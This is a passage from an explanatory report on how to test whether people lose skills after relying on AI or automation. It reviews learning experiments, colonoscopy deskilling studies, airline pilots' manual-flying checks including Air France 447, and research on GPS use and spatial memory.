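
Wu and colleagues also found that the number of requests didn't predict how much a person improved, but the share of time the person spent thinking before asking for help did, weakly. *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that compared people who used help with people who started at the same level and used none. The 24 heaviest users later placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly, compared with 4.99 for their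 counterparts, while light users did about as well as theirs. How much people think for themselves may therefore matter more than how often they ask, but participants in both experiments chose how to use the help, so the results don't establish cause.

### When AI use leaves people better off

AI can also raise unaided scores. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half could use ChatGPT or another AI tool, and the rest could use only ordinary sources such as Google and Wikipedia. All then took a short test without aids. The students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. The difference is 0.28 standard deviations, enough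 to move an average student above about 61% of the control group.

A week later, 205 of the students came back to take another test and write a new essay, both without AI. Those who had been given access to AI earlier still scored 3.9 points higher on the test, or 0.21 standard deviations, although a difference of that size could be chance (p = 0.068). Graders also rated their essays somewhat higher. Contractor and Reyes also pooled the results of 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. They note that much of the existing research tests specially designed tutors, which students don't normally use.

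These results probably differ from Liu and colleagues' mainly because the AI did different things for people. In the fraction trials, the assistant did exactly the work the test later required, so people who copied its answers missed the practice. The Middlebury test covered facts and concepts, and students most often used ChatGPT to explain them. Students with AI spent slightly less of their time writing and slightly more reading and searching. Only 9% of those who used AI relied on it purely to do the work for them. Graders rated their essays highly while they had AI, but a week later their essays were no better than the control group's.

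This explanation also fits the maths students and the engineers. It suggests that the results of an experiment on complaint letters would depend on whether people asked the assistant what a good complaint contains or told it to write one. Tom does the second, so the gains at Middlebury are little reassurance to him.

### Ways the test can mislead

A test that removes the AI without warning measures how people cope with the surprise as well as what they can do. Liu and colleagues told the AI group that the assistant would be missing for some problems, but not which ones. In their later trials, they also took away the control group's sidebar of tips or worked examples, but that is less disruptive than losing an assistant that can answer every problem. Warning people, as Maier and colleagues did, gives them a reason to learn while they still have help. As with preparation time, the right amount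 of warning depends on the kind of exit being tested.

Low stakes make people look less capable than they are. Liu and colleagues paid participants the same amount however many problems they solved, and told them so. Someone who skips a fraction problem under those conditions might work hard on a letter that could recover £200. Contractor and Reyes gave students lottery tickets for correct answers, and Wu and colleagues paid a bonus for each puzzle. Even small rewards like these make a low score more likely to reflect ability.

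Most of these experiments also test people within minutes of removing the AI. The fraction trials lasted about fifteen minutes in total, too short a time for adults to forget how to do fractions, so a fall in performance does not show lasting skill loss. The people who copied answers had missed fifteen minutes of practice that the control group got, and they may have been less willing to try. Either difference might disappear by the next day. Liu and colleagues say they don't know how long the effect lasts or whether it builds up with daily use. Evidence about months of use has to come from other studies, such as one that compared doctors' unaided colonoscopies before and after their clinics introduced AI.

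Hidden use of AI can bias the result in either direction. In an online trial, a participant who loses the sidebar can open another chatbot on a phone, which makes the AI group look more capable. If people in the control group do the same, the harm from AI looks larger than it is. Maier and colleagues asked people at the end whether they had been honest and excluded 11, but this catches only those who admit it. Supervising people in person doesn't fully solve the problem. At Middlebury, students who had been allowed AI broke the rules more often on the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it cut the estimated gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. In the second session, supervisors saw no rule-breaking and students reported none, so the later result is less likely to be biased by hidden AI use.

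Finally, the task may be one that nobody would do unaided. Adults who need to multiply fractions use a calculator, and few people have to put six objects in order from logical clues. Such tasks are useful for studying how help affects learning because they are easy to score and adjust. But a low score on them doesn't show that someone would struggle to leave an AI service, because people wouldn't have to do these tasks unaided after leaving it.

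The tester also needs to set a threshold for adequate performance, which none of these experiments did. They compare group averages, and a fall from 0.77 to 0.71 could leave everyone able to manage or push many people below the level they need. Reporting how many people in each group reach the threshold would show which happened.

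## Inferring skill loss from ordinary work

Records of ordinary work can cover the months of AI use that most withdrawal tests are too short to capture. They can stand in for a test if people who normally use a tool sometimes do the same job without it and someone can score the results. The best-known example is colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

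### What a before-and-after comparison assumes

The usual score is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It depends on the patients as well as the doctor. If *p* is the share of patients who have an adenoma and *s* is the doctor's chance of finding at least one in such a patient, the detection rate is *p* × *s*.

Suppose 40% of patients have an adenoma and doctors find one in 71% of those patients (invented figures). The detection rate is 0.40 × 0.71 = 28.4%. If it later drops to 22.4%, doctors may now be finding adenomas in only 56% of the patients who have them. But the rate would also drop to 22.4% if the doctors were as good as ever and only 31.5% of the new patients had an adenoma. A researcher who uses ordinary work therefore has to argue that the cases stayed equally hard, whereas in a withdrawal test the researcher can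 set everyone equally hard problems.

A fall in unaided results shows skill loss only if the same people handled similar cases in both periods and the results were scored the same way. People also can't have chosen which cases to do without the tool, because they would probably keep it for the hard ones. Workload, effort and anything else that affects the results must have stayed the same. If people tried less hard than before, the fall may reflect a change of habit instead of a loss of ability.

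### Four Polish clinics

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. The equipment then switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the doctors could not choose when to use it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the AI.

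Nineteen doctors did the 1,443 unaided colonoscopies. Each had done more than 2,000 in the past, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

| Colonoscopies without AI | Before | After | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found | 226 of 795 (28.4%) | 145 of 648 (22.4%) | −6.0 points (−10.5 to −1.6) |
| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.01) |
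| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.002 (−0.03 to 0.03) |

After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the second period.

### Objections and replies

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, worries most about differences between the patients in the two periods. Those in the second were younger (median age 59 instead of 62), and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues reply in their paper that they adjusted for such differences, and that having more men should have raised the detection rate. Age can't explain much of the fall either. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points to lower the overall rate by 6 points.

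Unmeasured differences are harder to rule out. The researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients were referred. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. If these people were less likely to have adenomas, adjusting for age and sex would not fully correct for the difference.

Results from the days with AI make this explanation more plausible. Doctors using it found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3%, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier. A randomised trial of the same device had reported a relative increase of about 20%, which would have raised the 28.4% to about 34%. Something may therefore have lowered detection both with and without AI. The cause could have been a difference in the patients or the schedule, but the results would also fit doctors having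 become less careful in general.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that a busier schedule may explain the lower detection rate. Colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more growths. But these figures exclude screening, which had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits.

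Withdrawal times would help here, because doctors inspect the bowel mainly while pulling the camera back out, and someone who hurries will probably find less. Budzyń and colleagues list the missing times as a limitation. Even with them, the cause might have stayed unclear. Doctors could have sped up because they had more patients or because they had come to expect the AI to catch things.

The study also has only nineteen doctors, and a few of them could account for much of the result. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The fourteen men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. If each group had kept its earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about 26 of them patients of the five women. Detection rates fell by about 1 to 12 percentage points across the four clinics, and they fell most at the two clinics with the highest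 starting rates. Budzyń and colleagues accept that an unusually high rate at those two clinics may simply have returned to normal.

The other outcomes neither confirm a loss of skill nor count against one, so critics make too much of them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes genuine skill loss as hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in adenomas per colonoscopy or in advanced adenomas. But adenomas per colonoscopy fell by about 20%, almost the same proportion as the main result, and the interval for advanced adenomas is wide enough to include a fall of nearly half.

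Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". They were more cautious later in 2025, when they and their co-author Yuichi Mori published a reply to journal readers' letters about the study. They called the work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real. They did not discuss the patient mix or the withdrawal times.

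### Studies that found no loss

Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial that did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost it. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of patients in the three periods. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's results differed significantly between the first period and the last.

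Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the doctors in their own study had stopped. The Polish effect may therefore reflect a habit that fades once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors' fallback capability would be better than their results on days without AI suggest.

But the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. These doctors also found no more with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. For the less experienced doctors, an average of 17 months passed between the first and last periods, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss.

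The same difficulty affects a three-year study at a single Japanese centre, where 53 doctors did 4,712 colonoscopies with or without AI. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving in their unaided work, and the others showed no significant change. Doctors in both groups might have improved more if they had never used AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, presents the study as reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI.

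Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, question the detection rate as a measure. In the Japanese data, doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients without AI and 0.7% with it. Henry and East suspect that AI draws attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. Okumura's team responds in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers are small (31 and 16 cancers) and that the patients probably differed in ways nobody measured. If Henry and East are right, a doctor could maintain a good detection rate while getting worse at finding dangerous growths.

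*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. One study is not enough to conclude that AI weakens doctors' skills, but the studies that found no loss are also too weak to rule it out.

### Stronger designs and who pays for them

A hospital could switch the AI off on randomly chosen days, so that similar patients have colonoscopies with and without it. That comparison measures only the tool's current benefit. To detect skill loss, the hospital also needs the doctors' unaided results from before the tool arrived. Alternatively, it could randomly assign some doctors many days without AI and others few, then compare their unaided work.

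Some patients might miss a diagnosis on AI-off days. Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. At those rates, in eight of every hundred patients examined on AI-off days, doctors would miss adenomas that they would have found with AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate as large as the Polish one, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the AI arrived and 820 after. About 66 patients in the second group would have adenomas missed because the AI was off.

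Switching AI off may harm patients less than the randomised trials suggest. A three-month trial of AI at Zhou's own hospital found no improvement in detection. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that some doctors in the randomised trials had already lost skill through using AI, which would make it look more useful than it is. Nobody yet knows how many cancers the extra detections prevent. In another of the letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend AI-off practice to preserve doctors' skills, so measuring doctors without AI might also help them keep those skills. They would allow practice in simulations, which put no patient at risk, as well as in real work.

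The number of patients needed also makes this a poor way to assess one doctor. A doctor who sees ten patients a month without AI would take almost seven years to reach 820.

Staggered introduction means giving the tool to different sites at different times, preferably in random order. The four Polish clinics all introduced AI within three weeks of one another. If two had waited until the summer, the suspension of screening would have affected all four while only two had AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, used a staggered introduction to study 5,179 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 14%. An employer who made a hundred such agents wait six months would therefore lose about as much work as fourteen agents do in that time. The comparison also ends once everyone has the tool, so it can't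 reveal a loss of skill that takes longer to appear.

A study by Strömberg and colleagues, which Trattner describes, applies this method to 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After adopting AI, the students got higher marks for homework and lower marks in closed-book exams. This is consistent with a loss of unaided ability, but the estimates rely on the assumption that later adopters show how earlier ones would have done without AI.

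Doctors who never get the tool can serve as a longer-lasting comparison. Suppose unaided detection falls from 28% to 22% among doctors who use AI, and from 28% to 25% among doctors who have never had it (invented figures). The estimated effect of AI is the difference between the two falls, 3 percentage points. This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, which is doubtful if the comparison group consists of doctors who refused it. The comparison group's patients also go without any benefit from AI for as long as the study lasts. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with and without AI. Those who had trained with it did better in their later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

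### Outages as natural experiments

An unplanned outage takes the tool away from everyone, so researchers don't have to. Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025) quotes the abstract of a study that used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors rely on it. Trading volume fell significantly while the service was down, especially in the shares of companies that had just published news. This suggests that some investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news, but they may have been able to interpret it themselves and preferred to wait.

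Suppose an office normally sends 40 complaint letters in an afternoon with an assistant's help, but sends only 10 during an outage. The next day it sends 20 more than usual, so 20 of the 30 missing letters were only late. The staff who put them off may or may not have been able to write them unaided, and the other 10 may have gone unwritten because the customers lost patience. The 10 letters sent during the outage are the only direct evidence of unaided ability, provided nobody switched to a rival assistant. A marker could compare them with letters from before the office had an assistant, but the outage letters may have been the easiest ones to write.

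Outages may also be more common when demand is high, so a researcher should compare the people affected with others who did similar work at the same time without the tool.

The results are easier to interpret when workers can't postpone the work. Customer-support agents have customers waiting, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that during outages the agents were still more productive than before they had the AI assistant, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions.

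People also have no reason to wait for a tool that is never coming back. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team looked at accountants who lost an automated system after using it for more than a decade. The system did not use AI, but the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. After so long, an employer would also need to check who had done those tasks before the system arrived, since newer staff may never have learned them.

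## Setting a standard and checking it regularly: manual flying

An employer that waits until a system is gone to check what its staff have forgotten will find out too late. Airlines test their pilots' manual flying at fixed intervals while the automation still works, because an autopilot can disconnect in mid-flight with hundreds of people on board. They set the tasks and the limits in advance.

### What pilots hand to automation

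Several systems help fly a modern airliner. The autopilot moves the controls and the autothrottle sets the engine power. The flight director calculates and displays the control movements needed to keep the aircraft on its path, so a pilot can fly by hand just by following them. The flight management computer tracks the aircraft's position and what comes next on the route, and an alerting system monitors the instruments for faults.

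"Flying by hand" can mean different things. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), a report by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, distinguishes four levels of automation. The pilot holds the controls at the two lowest levels, but has the flight director and the autothrottle only at the higher of the two. Pilots call flying from the basic instruments without the flight director "flying on raw data". Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, estimated that pilots use automation 90% of the time, but had no industry-wide data to confirm it.

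If the automation fails, pilots have to hold a safe speed and altitude, know where they are, and work out which instruments to trust. Unlike Ruth, who has thirty days to improve her letter-writing, they have no time to practise. Their fallback capability is therefore how well they can currently fly unassisted.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. The airspeed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected while the captain was out of the cockpit. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The captain returned about a minute and a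 half after the autopilot disconnected, but neither he nor the co-pilots recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

No message on the cockpit displays identified the failed speed readings as the cause of the problem. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell very low and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response.

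Air France's pilots had practised dealing with unreliable speed readings, but in a scenario they already knew. Their refresher training included no stalls. The BEA concluded that the exercises had not prepared crews for the real situation, partly because crews weren't startled by a scenario they knew.

One accident can't show how common skill loss is, and equipment and training also contributed to this one. But the accident is a good reason to test pilots without warning them what will fail. Although surprise can distort the results of an experiment on learning, coping with it is part of a pilot's task.

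### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The test included a similar failure of the speed readings. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience. They flew to an airport that most of them had never used, with different systems switched off at different times. A co-pilot working with the researchers carried out the pilots' instructions but gave no advice.

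The researchers graded most of the flying against fixed limits. They counted an error if a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or if the needle showing distance from the course reached the end of its scale. The table shows some of the results for pilots working without the automation that normally does each job.

| Task | What counted as an error | Errors |
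|---|---|---|
| Holding speed on arrival, on raw data | More than 10 knots off | 7 of 48 |
| Holding altitude on arrival, on raw data | More than 300 feet off | 5 of 48 |
| Staying on course on arrival, on raw data | Needle at the end of its scale | 1 of 48 |
| Identifying the point for abandoning a landing | At least 2 nautical miles out | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading after abandoning it | More than 10 degrees off | 6 of 16 |
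| Explaining a faulty heading indicator | No correct diagnosis | 7 of 16 |

Pilots held their speed and altitude on arrival nearly as well by hand as with the autopilot. They made 4 speed errors in 48 assignments even with the autopilot on, which makes the 7 they made on raw data less alarming. They did worse in the busier minutes after abandoning a landing, when they missed 14 of 64 speed assignments. Twelve of those misses were in one of the two hand-flown conditions, but the paper's text and table differ on which one.

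Navigating without the computer caused more trouble, and only one of the sixteen pilots made no errors. Nearly all of them could still tune the older radio equipment and fly to a beacon, but they made mistakes in keeping track of the flight. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart and said it aloud, then failed to descend to it. All sixteen had learned this kind of navigation early in their training, and none still practised it.

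The researchers also switched off the alerts and introduced three instrument faults. Pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't compare the suspect instrument with the others. When all the speed readings failed, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots had at most 2 warnings before resolving the problem, and the other half had 4 to 13. Those who said they practised handling confusing instrument readings in refresher training did no better than the rest.

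Casner and colleagues conclude that instrument scanning and aircraft control last well if pilots once learned them thoroughly, while the thinking skills fade. But they had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had kept practising, so they inferred the decline from what pilots said about their training. Diagnosing a fault may also have always been harder than holding an altitude. A 1971 experiment that first trained pilots to a known standard found the same pattern after four months without flying, which makes the conclusion more plausible.

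The researchers also asked the pilots every couple of minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Pilots who actively follow what the computer is doing may be maintaining their skill, much as people in Wu and colleagues' experiment improved more if they spent more of their time thinking before asking for help. But the pilots whose minds wandered may just have been less attentive people, and a correlation among sixteen pilots is imprecise.

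### Recent practice and long experience

The Boeing 747 mostly flies long routes, and long-haul pilots make few landings. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann compared such pilots with colleagues who land far more often. A European airline randomly selected 126 of its pilots, so the sample didn't consist of confident volunteers. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, describe the four groups:

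| Group | Pilots | Average age | Average flight hours | Landings in past 30 days | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 | 24.4 |

In the simulator, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown at Munich, in gusty wind and low cloud. Pilots had to fly the rest of the approach by hand, following the airport's radio beams, and the researchers measured how far the pilots strayed from the beams.

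Haslbeck and Hoermann found that long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and that the type of route predicted accuracy better than anything else they examined. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or years since flight school. Comparing long-haul first officers with short-haul captains helps to separate practice from age. The first officers were younger and had left flight school more recently, but had made only about a seventh as many landings in the past month. If time since training mattered most, they should have flown better than the captains.

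Comparing short-haul with long-haul pilots could not separate the effect of practice from the effect of the aircraft, because all the short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and all the long-haul pilots flew the much heavier A340. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar reply that Airbus designed the two to handle alike, so pilots should be able to fly both with similar precision. This makes the aircraft a less likely explanation for the difference between the groups but doesn't rule it out.

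*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) applied a licensing standard to find out whether the less accurate pilots were still good enough. The standard allows a pilot to stray from the beam by at most one dot on the cockpit display. The study tested 57 pilots from the two extreme groups, who probably also belong to the sample of 126. Seven of the 27 long-haul captains and two of the 30 short-haul first officers exceeded the limit.

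The captains' typical deviation was more than twice the first officers', which is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the difference in failures could be. Exact scores are therefore better for detecting a difference in skill, but the limit is needed to judge whether that difference matters. Twenty of the 27 captains still met the limit. Recent simulator training may explain part of the gap, since the first officers' latest sessions had included manual flying while the captains' had concentrated on decisions.

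Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, measured practice more directly. He asked pilots how much they had flown by hand, both recently and over the longer term, then had an examiner grade them on a demanding task. A significant proportion flew poorly. Recent hand-flying predicted how well they did, especially at controlling airspeed, but longer-term hand-flying did not. Ebbatson also recorded how they moved the controls, because pilots can sometimes hold the same path by working harder, and a test of the path alone would miss that extra effort.

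### How the findings fit together

Casner and colleagues found hand-flying largely intact and Haslbeck and Hoermann found it degraded, but the two results are compatible because they measured accuracy differently. Casner and colleagues did not count a 250-foot drift from an assigned altitude as an error, whereas even small deviations increased the average that Haslbeck and Hoermann used. Long-haul pilots can therefore be clearly less accurate than short-haul pilots and still seldom exceed limits as wide as Casner's.

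The studies also tested different parts of the job. Haslbeck and Hoermann's pilots followed two needles, so they needed little of the navigation and diagnosis that troubled Casner's pilots most. A check that tested only needle-following would miss the weaknesses that contributed to the loss of Air France 447. Given Ebbatson's results, lack of recent practice is the most likely reason for poor hand-flying. But none of the three teams assigned practice at random, and pilots who are good at flying by hand may also choose to do it more often.

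Nobody has shown that office work follows the same pattern. If it does, the years Ruth once spent writing letters are a poor guide to how well she can write one today. She might also keep writing fluently while getting worse at finding the mistake in a bill. A tester should therefore give her a bill and see whether she finds the mistake without being told which charge to dispute.

### Rules, checks and audits

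The simplest safeguard is a recency rule. In the United States and Europe, airline pilots must generally have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. At the rates in the table, the average long-haul pilot makes seven to ten landings in that time and easily satisfies the rule, yet these were the pilots who flew less accurately. Landings are easy to count, but the count doesn't measure skill, and a pilot may fly by hand for only a few minutes before each one.

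Recency rules can still reflect how quickly different skills fade. Casner and colleagues wrote in 2014 that US rules let pilots go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility. Pilots lost the right to fly on instruments, which is mentally harder, after only six months.

Proficiency checks test manual flying directly. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) reports that US airline pilots must pass checks every year, including some in a simulator, and that European pilots must be checked every 12 months to stay qualified on an aircraft type. Examiners compare the flying with published limits such as the one-dot rule, and pilots who fail can't carry passengers until they pass.

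But manual flying is usually a brief part of a longer exercise. According to Leonidov, the rules don't require regular hand-flying between annual checks, and examiners don't consistently assess it separately from managing the automation. Examiners who let candidates rely on the autopilot are grading how well they fly with its help, and one pilot who conducts checks for the FAA told the inspector general's auditors that most candidates "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid mistakes.

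Regulators have mostly encouraged hand-flying on ordinary flights without requiring it. The FAA issued a safety alert in January 2013 asking airlines to promote it, and repeated the advice in 2017. Its European counterpart gave similar advice in 2013. The FAA went further in training, where a rule required airlines to add hand-flown arrivals and departures, stall recovery, and flying without reliable airspeed readings by 2019.

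The Office of Inspector General reported in January 2016 that the FAA didn't know whether the encouragement was working. Its auditors visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81. Only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions, and one of these allowed it only in "low-threat" surroundings, but its managers said their pilots rarely if ever flew in such surroundings. None of the nine airlines specified how much time pilots should spend flying by hand in their initial simulator training.

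The auditors recommended standards for judging whether pilots get enough training in manual flying. The FAA agreed and pointed to its new training rule, but the auditors left the recommendation open because the FAA had not explained how it knew the extra training would be enough. The audit covered only nine airlines, and it is evidence of poor monitoring, not of poor flying. Leonidov's account suggests that the gap between annual checks remained almost ten years later.

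Asking pilots how much they practise wouldn't show how well they fly by hand. The inspector general cites a study by Michael Gillen of 30 experienced US airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Their average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for take-offs, on a five-point scale where 4 met the FAA's standard. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, these were "first look" manoeuvres, which pilots fly without a briefing. Testing people before their refresher training, as Gillen did, gives a better idea of how they would cope on an ordinary day.

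Watching people at work has limits too. The BEA estimated that French inspectors made about 80 checks a year on Air France's 350,000 flights. Crews knew what the inspectors expected, even on unscheduled visits, and generally avoided showing their weaknesses.

### What other tasks can borrow

Someone testing Ruth's ability to write letters without AI could copy four parts of this system: a defined task, an allowed margin of error, a set time between checks and paid practice. The task might be to find the error in an electricity bill and write a letter disputing it within an hour, using past bills and a spellchecker but no AI.

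The standard should set a tolerance for each part of the task that could make the whole fail. Good control of speed doesn't make up for flying at the wrong altitude. Similarly, a letter disputing a charge might have to identify the right charge, support the complaint and ask for a remedy, and fail if any of these is missing, however well it is written. The marker should also keep the full score, because a person's skill can decline without changing whether they pass.

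The invented scores for Ruth show why the interval between checks matters. She fell from 71 to 52 in two years, and her threshold is 60. If she declined at a steady rate, a check after one year would have found her at 61.5. She would have passed, dropped below the threshold about two months later, and stayed there for ten months until the next annual check. Checks every six months would have caught this about four months after she dropped below the threshold. A marker could have caught the decline at the first annual check by noticing that she had lost 9.5 points and was only just passing. Real skills may not decline steadily, so the right interval depends on evidence about the particular task.

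Airlines pay for the simulators and for the pilots' time. An office could do the same on a small scale. Giving each of its forty clerks two hours a quarter to work without AI would take 320 hours a year, or about 0.5% of their working time if each works 1,700 hours. (These figures are also invented.) People at home would have to practise in their own time, and many might not want to, since METR had difficulty recruiting developers to work without AI. A consumer organisation could make practice easier by publishing sample bills with marked answers.

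The lack of a simulator matters less for letters, since a practice bill is easy to make and closely resembles a real one. It matters more for judging a health claim, because a practice question can't reproduce the worry of being ill. Examiners are harder to replace than simulators, because somebody has to mark the letters consistently and a private user has no employer or regulator to arrange it.

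A regulator can also order pilots to take a test and ground those who fail, but most people have no licence to lose. Nobody can order Ruth to take one, and taking her assistant away if she failed would only leave her worse off. A test for people like her would have to be voluntary, so those who took it would probably be more confident than those who didn't. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues avoided most of this selection bias because the airline put the experiment on its pilots' work schedules. An employer could schedule a test the same way, but a national survey of private users could not.

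Pilots also share one standard because they use the same runways, but the score Ruth needs depends partly on how her electricity company handles complaints. Regular checks also depend on people having mastered the skill first. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to future pilots who get less basic training. An annual check would only show that Tom still can't write the letter.

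## Separating cause from habit: satellite navigation and spatial memory

Pilots who have recently flown by hand do it better, but skilled pilots may also choose to fly by hand more often. Research on satellite navigation has the same problem. People who rely heavily on GPS tend to know less about their surroundings. GPS may have weakened their ability to find their way, or they may use it because they have always got lost easily. Topete, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *How is GPS used?* that both could be true, since people who doubt their sense of direction may use GPS more, practise less and get worse.

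Suppose fifty drivers score 80 on a test of finding their way and use GPS for an hour a week, while another fifty score 60 and use it for five hours (invented figures). If the groups already scored 80 and 60 before they ever used GPS, it hasn't lowered their scores. If all hundred once scored 80, heavy use becomes the leading explanation for the second group's decline. A survey today would give the same result in both cases, so a researcher needs the earlier scores to tell them apart.

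### Fifty drivers in two virtual mazes

In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. Interviewers asked each person how much they used GPS and how this had changed over the years, then estimated their lifetime hours of GPS use.

In the first maze, twelve paths led out from a central platform, with landmarks such as mountains and pyramids in the distance. Participants saw the paths two at a time and learned which of each pair led to an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently. Someone who had learned "go left when I see the pyramids" would go wrong, while someone who had learned that the object was a little to the right of the pyramids would still find it. Learning a fixed turn resembles following GPS instructions, whereas learning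 the object's location requires people to know where things are. Casner's pilots also had trouble keeping track of their position once they had no flight computer. In the second maze, participants collected objects from eight paths and then drew a map from memory.

People with more lifetime hours of GPS use did slightly worse when they first saw the new pairs (a correlation of −0.22), drew poorer maps (−0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26). They learned both mazes about as quickly as people with fewer hours. But Dahmani and Bohbot used one-tailed intervals, which test for an effect in only one direction. A two-tailed 95% interval for a correlation of −0.22 among 50 people runs from about −0.47 to 0.06, so these results could be due to chance.

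About three years later, the researchers invited everyone back. They had not planned this follow-up, and many participants had moved away or could not be reached, so only 13 returned. After adjusting for initial scores and earlier GPS use, the researchers found that those who had used GPS most in the meantime had declined most in map drawing (−0.52) and on the second trial with the new pairs (−0.68). They found no such pattern on the first trial (0.05).

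The retest is the strongest part of the design because it compares people with their own earlier scores, but 13 participants are too few for a firm conclusion. The usual confidence interval for the map-drawing result runs from about −0.85 to 0.12, and one or two unusual participants could have produced the result. Dahmani and Bohbot also warn that some of their correlations may be spurious.

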